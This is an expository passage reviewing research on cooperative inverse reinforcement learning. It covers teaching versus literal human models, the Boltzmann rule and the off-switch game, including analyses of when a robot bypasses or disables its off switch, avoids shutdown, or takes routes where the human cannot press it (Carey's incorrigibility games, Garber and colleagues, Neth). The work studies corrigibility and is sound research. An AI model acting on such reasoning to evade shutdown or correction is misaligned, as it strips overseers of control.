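If a researcher fixes the human's policy in advance, the robot only has to find its best response to that policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the older methods as cases of this problem. They call the usual assumption *demonstration by expert*, meaning that the person acts as if no robot existed. The robot's best response is to form a belief about θ by IRL and then, once it acts alone, to plan for the average θ under that belief, in line with Ramachandran and Amir's averaging theorem. They present the Boltzmann human of Bayesian and maximum-entropy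 IRL as a "noisily expert" variation on the same fixed policy.

So the inherited model is one of many policies a human could follow in this game. A human who understood the game might not choose it, as an example about office supplies shows.

The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes a batch, and the game ends. The human can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

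To an expert who ignores the robot, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. One of each is among the best choices only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and a mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes the mixed batch, which is still worth 50, while 90 staples are worth only 45.

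A human who foresees this is choosing among totals of 92 staples, 92 paperclips, or 51 of each. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 92θ and 51, so making one of each is now the best choice for any θ from 41/92 to 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). At θ = 0.49, the human loses 0.02 by not making two staples but gains 4.1 from the robot's better batch. The robot's responses are still optimal given this new behaviour, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the proof.

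The theorem establishes only that such games exist. In this one, teaching raises the total reward only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all values of θ.

Replacing the perfect expert in the robot's model with a noisily rational one does not change the outcome here unless β is below about a third. With β = 1, a robot that sees two staples estimates an average θ of about 0.35 and still makes 90 staples, and after one of each it still makes the mixed batch, so the human has the same reason to teach as before. At values of β below about a third, the robot learns so little that it makes 50 of each whatever it sees, and teaching is pointless.

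Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn, even when this means giving up some reward. These users deliberately depart from the behavior the robot assumes, so the differences do not average out as random slips would.

### A simulated teacher

The 2016 experiments measured how much teaching could help in a larger problem. A simulated human moved around a grid for the first half of the game. The researchers then put the robot on a random square and let it move on its own. The reward of each square depended on its distance from 3 or 10 fixed points, with a random weight for each point. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL throughout, so it modeled the human as a noisy expert.

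One simulated human was an expert who only collected reward. The other was a teacher, who first calculated the feature counts the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, then looked for a path that earned a good reward and came close to those counts. In the paper's illustration, the teacher visits both good areas, while the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little from the expert except where that square is.

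The researchers drew 500 sets of weights for each condition and tried both humans on the same sets. *Regret* is the reward that the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. Lower is better in every row:

| | Expert, 3 features | Teacher, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teacher, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in predicted paths (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
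| Error in the rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The robot did better on every measure when the human was teaching. With ten features, its estimate of the rewards was only slightly better, but its regret fell by almost three quarters, so it must have learned the parts of the reward that mattered for steering.

The robot performed far better in the teaching conditions, even though its human model was wrong there, because the teacher chose departures that a maximum-entropy learner would interpret correctly. To do this, the teacher had to know exactly which algorithm the robot was running. The experiment involved no real people, and a person who guessed wrongly about the algorithm might teach the robot something false.

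A follow-up experiment varied β (λ in the paper), which sets how rational the robot expects the human to be. The teacher's regret was lowest at an intermediate value. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing, as in the kitchen example. At very high β, it can't distinguish among the many rewards that have the same best path.

Suppose spot A is worth 1, and the robot must learn whether spot B is worth 0.9 or 0.1. A perfect expert would go to A in both cases, so a robot that expects one cannot learn B's value from a visit to B. At β = 5, a Boltzmann chooser picks B 38% of the time if it is worth 0.9 and 1% of the time if it is worth 0.1. A teacher can then show that B is good by spending about a third of the time there. At β = 50, both figures are below 1%, and the teacher has almost no way to show that B is good.

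A moderate β worked best in this experiment because it made the robot's expectations differ from one reward to the next. β usually represents how noisy the human is, but the simulated teacher made no random errors. A researcher who measured a real teacher's errors and set β to match could therefore end up with a worse learner.

### Agreeing on a code

Teaching can fail if the two players disagree about what an action means. Hadfield-Menell proves in his dissertation that a human and a robot can each respond as well as possible to the other and still do worse than they would with different strategies. In his construction, the human has several equally good routes during the demonstration, and one feature, lava, never varies there. A human who picks among the routes at random tells the robot nothing about lava. They would do better if one route meant "lava is good" and another meant "lava is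 bad". The opposite code would work equally well, but if the human used one code and the robot used the other, the robot would get lava wrong every time.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that equilibria in CIRL need careful thought, and he contrasted two ways for a person to convey a goal. If the person just does the task and the robot infers the goal, the robot relies only on people being able to do roughly what they want, and the size of their mistakes puts some limit on how wrong the robot can be. If the person uses actions as an arbitrary code, they can convey far more, but a small mismatch in the code could make the robot do the opposite of what they want. On this view, the old assumption of an expert who ignores the robot is inefficient but fairly safe.

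### A Boltzmann human who teaches

The optimal pair requires a perfect human, and the noisy expert never teaches. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combined the two by keeping the Boltzmann rule, for which they cite Luce, and changing the value inside it:

P(aᴴ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

Here b is the robot's belief about θ. Q now measures how well the team will do, including the effect of the human's action on what the robot believes and does next. In the office-supplies game with θ = 0.49, the same formula with β = 1 predicts that a Boltzmann human makes one of each item about 33% of the time if they count only their own two items, and 98% of the time if they also count the robot's batch.

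The calculation is circular, because the robot's interpretation of an action depends on Q, and Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action. Fisac and colleagues solve it backwards from the last step. At each step, they look for an interpretation and a set of Q-values that are consistent with each other. They assume the human can work out the robot's belief, and treat any error the human makes in doing so as part of the noise.

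A cooking game illustrates the result. The human wants soup, but the robot initially thinks they want salad. At one point the human waits. Someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so a robot that expects the human to teach it infers that they want soup. A robot that expects the human to ignore it never works out the recipe from the same actions.

In simulations with four recipes and β = 5, the human-robot team cooked the right one 97% of the time, against 46% for standard IRL with a human who ignored the robot's uncertainty. The figures were 70% and 38% at β = 2.5, and 29% and 24% at β = 1, so teaching hardly helped when the human was very noisy. The robot always had the correct human model, including β, so these figures measure what teaching can achieve without misspecification.

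### Other rules for the human

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coordinator's long list of decision rules. A planning program that works backwards from the end of the game already has a candidate plan for the robot, which says how it will respond to each human action. The human knows θ and the state, so for each θ the program can calculate the value of every human action under that plan. It can then fill in what the human will do instead of searching through all the rules:

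value of plan = reward now + γ × Σ P(aᴴ | Q-values) × Q(aᴴ)

The sum runs over the human's actions. In a cooking game with three recipes, the new method cut the solution time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, but the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds.

The gain in speed does not depend on the form of P, which can put all its weight on the best action, follow the Boltzmann rule, or pick the best action except for an occasional random one. The gain requires that the human's choice depend on Q-values that take account of the robot's response. A cook who always starts with the bread out of habit does not meet this condition. The researcher still has to decide which rule to give the robot.

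Malik and colleagues tested what happens when that decision is wrong. They simulated four kinds of human and four robots, each planning for one of these humans, and recorded how often the pair cooked the right one of four recipes:

| Actual human | Robot expects rational teacher | Robot expects Boltzmann teacher | Robot expects rational non-teacher | Robot expects Boltzmann non-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
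| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Boltzmann teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational non-teacher | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Boltzmann non-teacher | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behavior affected success more than the robot's model of the human did. Two robots modeled the human as a teacher and one modeled a rational human who did not teach, and all three did about equally well with a teacher. Only the robot that modeled a noisy non-teacher, the standard model in IRL, did worse with teachers, succeeding about a quarter less often. With a rational non-teacher, the robot with the correct model scored 70%, while a robot with the wrong model scored 74%. The correct model should not do worse, so the table contains some sampling or planning error.

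They also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, knowing that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not. The student got more recipes right across all the tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Its lead was clear on the hardest task, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, which suggests that people may teach without much prompting, at least in a game that lasts two moves.

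In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues instead take the human's policy as given. The human then becomes part of the robot's environment, and the robot has an ordinary POMDP to solve. The policy can be Boltzmann-rational or include a known bias. Hadfield-Menell uses the same construction in his dissertation and notes that it does not account for the fact that people may change their behaviour in response to the robot's. The researcher must also find the right policy, and in 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues still listed accurate modelling of human users among the obstacles to larger assistance games.

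All of these models assume that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and studies a person who is still learning what they like by trying the options. It finds that people who do better on their own are not always easier to help.

### Which wrong guess costs more

A designer may not know whether people will try to teach the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asks which assumption is safer. The *literal* human is the noisy expert, and the literal robot assumes it is learning from a literal human. The *pedagogic* human chooses demonstrations that will inform a literal robot, and the pedagogic robot assumes it is learning from a pedagogic human.

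Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed, and it sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, the literal robot, which assumes a literal human, now gives "grass is allowed" a probability of one third, while the pedagogic robot, which assumes a pedagogic human, gives it zero. If the person was literal and happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot is certain of something that may be false. When the literal robot is wrong about the person, it is only less certain than it should be that grass is forbidden.

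Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the two players share a payoff. From best to worst, the pairs are:

1. pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

The first pair is at least as good as the second because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human. The second is at least as good as the third because the pedagogic human improves on literal behaviour, given a literal robot. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The proof doesn't use the Boltzmann formula, but it needs each robot to have an exact model of the human it expects.

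They then tested the robots on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from people in 2016. Sixty participants moved around a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which could be safe or carry a two-point penalty. Half of the conditions rewarded participants only for their own score. In the other half, participants also earned whatever a later learner scored after watching them. The robots had to infer which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. Both robots used Boltzmann models, and the pedagogic one added a bonus for raising the learner's belief in the true combination.

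As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both were paired with people who were teaching, but not significantly so. In simulations, where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better.

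Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

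A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the participants' moves much more accurately than a model of either alone, but a robot that used it inferred the rewards no better. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example that has two possible goals and three possible demonstrations. The first demonstration occurs only with goal 1, the third only with goal 2, and the second with both. Of the two models they compare, the better predictor gives their data of nine demonstrations four times the probability that the other does, but it assigns the two goals equal probability after the second demonstration. The other model predicts less well because it overestimates how often people with goal 2 give the second demonstration. The same error makes it assign goal 2 a higher probability after that demonstration, which is correct two times out of three in the data. It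 therefore gives the true goals a higher probability overall, 14.8% against 12.5%.

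## The off-switch game, 2017

In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell's objection is that a robot with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared online in 2016 and at a conference in 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when a robot that is trying to help would let a person switch it off. Their game is a small case of CIRL in which each player makes one decision.

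### Three options for the robot

Suppose a household robot finds a box of old papers and considers throwing it out. Let U be the value to the human of throwing out the box. The human knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can throw out the box at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. Both players receive the same payoff:

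| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot act |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot act when the action is worth U. The robot waits if Δ is positive.

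In the example, the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the papers are clutter, in which case throwing them out is worth +10, and a 10% chance that the human needs them, in which case it is worth −10. Throwing them out at once is therefore worth 9 − 1 = 8 on average. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot waits only if waiting is worth more than 8.

The robot gains nothing by waiting if the human's decision is unrelated to U. If E[U] is 8 and the human switches the robot off at random half the time, waiting is worth 4. In general, waiting for a random decision is worth some fraction of E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U], the value of acting immediately, and 0, the value of switching itself off. So the robot has a reason to wait only if it expects the human's decision to depend on whether the action is good.

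### A human who never errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first assume that the human is perfectly rational, and they prove in Theorem 1 that Δ is then never negative. When U is positive, the human lets the robot act, so waiting gives U, the same as acting. When U is negative, the human presses the switch, so waiting gives 0, the same as switching off. Waiting therefore matches the better alternative for every value of U, so its average can't be lower than that of either alternative.

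If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. In the example, waiting is worth 9, so Δ = 1, which is the 10% chance of harm times the 10 points of harm that the human prevents. The same argument proves the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

The size of Δ still depends on how sure the robot is. If it were 99.9% sure the papers were clutter, Δ would be only 0.01, and even a small loss from asking could outweigh it. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the result holds only if human feedback is free, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024).

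Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove a converse. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is certain the papers are clutter expects 10 from acting. If the human lets it act 99% of the time, it expects 9.9 from waiting. Even with a perfect human it would only be indifferent, because the human could tell it nothing new. (The published formula for this case has its two lines the wrong way round, but the conclusion is correct.)

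The paper's best-known claim is that uncertainty about the objective gives a robot a reason to keep its off switch. That claim comes from this part of the analysis, which does not use β, τ, Luce's work or maximum entropy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the Boltzmann human afterwards, as "only a very simple kind of suboptimality".

### A human who slips

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues motivate this step with the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. A responsible designer would not give that passenger an off switch. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and a toddler would struggle to understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly. Whether a robot should defer to a human therefore depends on the robot's uncertainty and on how well the human makes decisions.

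The noisily rational human lets the robot act with probability:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / τ))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, one worth U and one worth 0, with τ = 1/β.

In the example, the gain and the possible harm are both 10, so the human decides correctly with the same probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 / τ)) in either case. Waiting is then worth:

0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 1

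This exceeds 8 only if p is above 0.9, which requires τ to be below about 4.55.

| Noise level τ | Human decides correctly | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.00 | Wait |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.93 | Wait |
| 4.55 | 90% | 8.00 | Indifferent |
| 10 | 73.1% | 6.31 | Act |
| ∞ | 50% | 4.00 | Act |

The threshold of 90% equals the robot's confidence that the papers are clutter because the possible gain and harm are equal. In that case, Δ is the size of the stakes multiplied by the difference when the robot's confidence is subtracted from the human's reliability, so the robot defers to people who are more likely to be right than it is.

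Under the Boltzmann rule, the human's reliability also rises with the stakes. If τ = 10 and both outcomes are multiplied by ten, so that the papers are worth +100 or −100, the human decides correctly more than 99.99% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 90 and acting is worth 80, so the robot waits for the same person it would not have waited for when the stakes were 10. If the person were right 73.1% of the time whatever the stakes, waiting would be worth 63 and the robot would act.

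So a robot that assumes a Boltzmann human is most willing to defer when the stakes are highest. This is very desirable in a safety mechanism, and it comes from the assumption that people rarely make large mistakes. The toddler doesn't fit that assumption well, because a brake failure is more dangerous than a wrong turn but no easier for a toddler to understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent the toddler by a high noise level, but under their formula even a very noisy human presses the switch reliably once the danger is great enough.

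### The formula for a Gaussian belief

Theorem 2 covers beliefs in which U can take any value. It assumes that the robot's belief is Gaussian, a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action when the action becomes slightly better. A *correction* is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would act on its own, so pressing the switch is a correction. If μ is negative, the robot would switch itself off, so letting it act is a correction.

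The proof uses a standard identity for Gaussian variables, which gives the value of waiting as:

E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]

If μ is positive, the best alternative is acting, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ² × E[π′(U)] − μ × (1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the human presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, and the formula follows directly.

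The term with |μ| is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The term with σ² is what it gains because the human's decisions follow U. When μ = 0, acting and switching off have the same expected value, so the robot would lose nothing from random corrections. In that case, it waits for a noisily rational human, however noisy.

The identity requires the Gaussian belief, which is why the example of the papers, with only two possible values, required a separate calculation. But it holds for any smooth policy, not just the Boltzmann rule, including one based on Thurstone's normally distributed noise. Suppose the human allows the action with probability Φ(U/3), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and the robot's belief has a mean of 3 and a variance of 16. The average slope is about 0.067 and the chance of a correction is about 27%, so Δ = 1.07 − 0.82 = 0.24 and the robot waits.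 With a variance of 7, Δ = 0.53 − 0.68 = −0.15, and the robot bypasses the same human.

The logistic form adds a simple expression for the slope:

π′(U) = π(U) × (1 − π(U)) / τ

The slope is small when the human almost always makes the same decision, and also when τ is large, because the decision then depends little on U. This helps to interpret Theorem 2, but the theorem also holds for humans who are not Boltzmann-rational. It implies that for any human, if the average slope is negative, so that the human tends to stop the better actions, the robot never prefers to wait.

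Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of uncertainty in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian figure. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that doesn't know what people want is bad at picking an action worth proposing.

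### Errors in one direction

Theorem 2 tells a robot what to do if it knows how the human decides. It doesn't protect a robot that has the wrong human model. Suppose the robot assumes a noisily rational human with τ = 2, and so expects 8.93 from waiting for a decision about the papers. Two kinds of systematic error have very different effects on what it gets:

| Actual human | Lets clutter go | Lets needed papers go | Value of waiting |
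|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, as assumed | 99.3% | 0.7% | 8.93 |
| Mistakes needed papers for clutter | 99.3% | 99.3% | 7.95 |
| Mistakes clutter for needed papers | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.05 |

Someone who mistakes needed papers for clutter approves almost everything, so waiting is worth 7.95, slightly less than the 8 from acting at once. The robot expected the human to catch the one bad case in ten, but the off switch provides almost no protection. Someone who can't bear to throw anything away stops nearly every useful action, so waiting is worth almost nothing.

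A robot that suspected these errors could include them in its model. It would still wait unless it was about 95% sure that the human mistook needed papers for clutter, but it would act if it had even an 11% suspicion that the human would stop everything. With a fully accurate model of either person, it would bypass them. This is the right decision under the game's payoffs, because acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7.95 or 0.05, depending on the person. A better model of human error can therefore make a robot less willing to defer, and in both cases the off switch keeps working because the robot uses the inaccurate Boltzmann model.

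Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, challenged the Boltzmann rule directly, along with the Gaussian belief. They considered neither assumption realistic and replaced both with five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average benefit when good, its average harm when bad, and the human's reliability in each of those two situations. Waiting beats acting when the harm that the human prevents exceeds the benefit that the human blocks:

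P(bad) × P(stopped if bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(stopped if good) × average benefit

For the noisily rational human in the example, the two sides of the condition are 0.99 and 0.06, so the robot waits. For the human who mistakes needed papers for clutter, they are 0.007 and 0.06, so the robot acts. The condition applies to systematic errors as well as random ones, because it allows the human's reliability to be high for good actions and low for bad ones.

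To make the game fit standard game theory, Wängberg and colleagues represent a fallible human as a rational player whose preferences are sometimes reversed. With only two options, every mistake looks like a correct choice by someone who wants the opposite. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this unrealistic and object that the robot in this version never learns from the human's preferences.

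The five numbers are also less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest. Multiplying reliability by average benefit is correct only if mistakes are unrelated to the size of the benefit, but under the Boltzmann rule mistakes become rarer as the benefit grows. Suppose τ = 2 and a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, for an average of 10. The human allows good actions 81% of the time, so the formula gives a value of 8.1. The true value is 9.8, because nearly all the mistakes happen when the action is worth only 1. The formula therefore understates how useful Boltzmann humans are.

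### Orders instead of a switch

The off-switch game lasts for one decision and takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In a longer relationship, the robot would learn from the human and become less uncertain. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They kept the Boltzmann human and expected-utility reasoning, so their paper mostly extends the original analysis.

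"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is noisily rational, the robot gradually learns their preferences and eventually follows only the orders that are right. The less rational the human is, the more the robot can gain in the long run by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns. The robot's initial incentive to leave its off switch working therefore weakens as it learns.

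Milli and colleagues then ask what happens if the robot assumes the wrong noise level τ. A robot that picks the single reward function that best explains the orders takes the same actions whatever τ it assumes, because τ only rescales the rewards it estimates and doesn't change which action looks best. A wrong τ can change the actions of the theoretically optimal robot, which averages over its whole belief, because τ determines how much weight it gives to orders and how much to its prior.

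This robustness covers only a wrong value of τ within the Boltzmann rule, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that "humans are not truly noisily rational". The robustness also does not extend to the robot's decision whether to wait in the off-switch game, which changes when τ passes 4.55 in the papers' example.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues found a more serious weakness in the robot's model of what the human might want. The simulated human cared about ten features of each action. When the robot's model lacked some of them, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and the human could have been better off with a robot that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

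They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, even those it would otherwise reject. It then checks, for each order, whether a robot that had seen only that order would have chosen to follow it. A robot that picks the best-fitting reward function should nearly always have done so. If many orders fail this check, the robot's model is probably missing something the human cares about, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did almost no harm when they weren't.

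### A robot with the wrong prior

Theorem 1 relies on CIRL's shared prior, which makes the robot's belief about U correct on average. Suppose the true chance of harm from throwing out the papers is still 10%, but the designers give the robot a prior of 0.1%. With τ = 2 and an exactly correct model of the human, the robot expects 9.98 from acting and about 9.92 from waiting. It therefore acts without consulting the human, although the true expected values are still 8 for acting and 8.93 for waiting.

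*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of games built around this problem. In one, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which leads the robot to value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with the error prefers the risky action regardless of its beliefs about the human or the human's orders. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The human gains at most 2 in each of the other games, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected reward.

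Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Hard-coding the robot to shut down on command raises the human's expected reward to 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the human can't press the switch, the faulty robot takes it.

Carey also tried compensating the robot for shutting down. If the compensation is too large, even a correctly programmed robot shuts itself down instead of working. If it exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have received, even the smallest side benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

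The robot in these games assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random, whatever the stakes. This differs from the Boltzmann rule, but the difference doesn't affect Carey's argument against the shared prior and the assumption that the robot has the correct form of the reward function.

One reply is that the faulty robot misbehaves because it assigns zero probability to a programming error, and that a broad enough prior would give it a reason to defer to the human again. Carey answers that reasoning over every possible reward function is intractable, so real systems will use shortcuts, and people want an off switch for when those shortcuts fail. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

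Carey doubts that a robot could find such errors with the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then carry out the bad action every time.

### What the human cannot see

Theorem 1 also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and keep the others. Their human is perfectly rational, both players start from the same prior, and both maximize the same expected payoff. Their result is therefore not an objection to the Boltzmann rule, the shared prior or expected-utility reasoning.

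They illustrate it with an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
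| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and presses the switch. A human with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and lets the code run. The overall average is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The human responds as before, and the average rises to 7/4. This is the highest average they can reach, so always deferring to a perfectly rational human is no longer optimal.

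The original theorem still holds in a more general form. The assistant can always defer if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but if the human knows the full number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking.

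Better communication doesn't always make an assistant more likely to defer, either. An assistant that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing an assistant one more possible message changes its behaviour from always deferring to almost never deferring.

In these games, the human gets a higher payoff when the assistant acts without asking. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, which is a reason to be wary of such an assistant. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

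An uninformed but rational person can also look like one who makes systematic errors. A human with version 1.0 who doesn't know what kind of code the assistant has will stop legacy code every time, even though running it would be worth +3. If a robot assumed that this human could see everything and was noisily rational with τ = 1, it would expect them to stop an action worth +3 only 5% of the time. After being stopped a few times, it would conclude that the human didn't want the files deleted.

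### Whether the robot wants to learn

Theorem 1 treats the human's decision as free information. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI might still not defer, either because it doesn't value learning or because, even if it does, it isn't certain to learn people's actual preferences.

The theorem that free information never hurts on average applies to agents that maximize expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An AI that makes decisions differently may have reason to avoid information, and so might not value learning.

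In the simplest version of the off-switch game, the human is perfectly rational, so waiting gives the better of U and 0 in every case. A robot would have no reason to prefer another option under any sensible decision rule. If the human can make mistakes, the rule matters. For example, a robot that judged each option by its worst possible outcome would switch itself off instead of waiting, because the human might let it throw out papers they needed.

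Neth's other reason concerns the human model and applies to the Boltzmann human as well as to people with systematic biases. The problem can persist even without noise. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if the same action is optimal for two goals, a robot watching a Boltzmann human can remain uncertain of the true goal even as β goes to infinity.

Suppose boiling the kettle is the only sensible first step for someone who wants instant coffee, while someone who wants fresh coffee is equally likely to start by boiling the kettle or grinding beans. If the robot starts from even odds and sees a perfectly rational person boil the kettle, it gives instant coffee a probability of two thirds. A higher β cannot raise that probability, because the person already makes no mistakes.

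### Two values in one choice

The Boltzmann rule gives every option a single value. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people often judge options by several standards that don't reduce to one, and that this matters for the off switch.

The first step is to rebuild the game so that the robot learns from data. The human sends the robot a list of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's utility function, then decides whether to adopt a new option, keep the current one or defer to the human. The human's choices contain normally distributed noise, as in Thurstone's model, instead of the Boltzmann rule's logistic noise.

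The original conclusions still hold, which supports the view that the exact shape of the noise matters little. A robot never has a reason to avoid supervision by a perfectly rational human, and it defers to a fallible one only if it is uncertain about their preferences. When Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message, however, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

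They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that used a single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and the choice of approximation made little difference. An earlier version of the argument, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), left open how the results depend on the robot's prior.

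Their objection to the Boltzmann rule begins when the human has two utility functions. Suppose someone judges drinks by taste and by how well they sleep afterwards. If someone else forces them to choose, they weigh the two standards against each other, and the weights vary a little from day to day. Say that the weight on taste averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest goes to sleep. Now compare two choices:

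| Choice | Difference in taste | Difference in sleep | Average difference | Picks the first drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tea or bad tea | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 100% |
| Coffee or tea | +4 | −3 | +0.5 | 76% |

The average difference in value is the same in both choices, so a Boltzmann model with a fixed τ gives them the same probability. But this person is perfectly consistent when one drink is better by both standards, and not when they have to trade one standard against the other. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks to the robot like a noisy chooser whose noise level depends on the options. A robot that is certain of the person's preferences would interpret the conflict between standards as unreliability and stop deferring.

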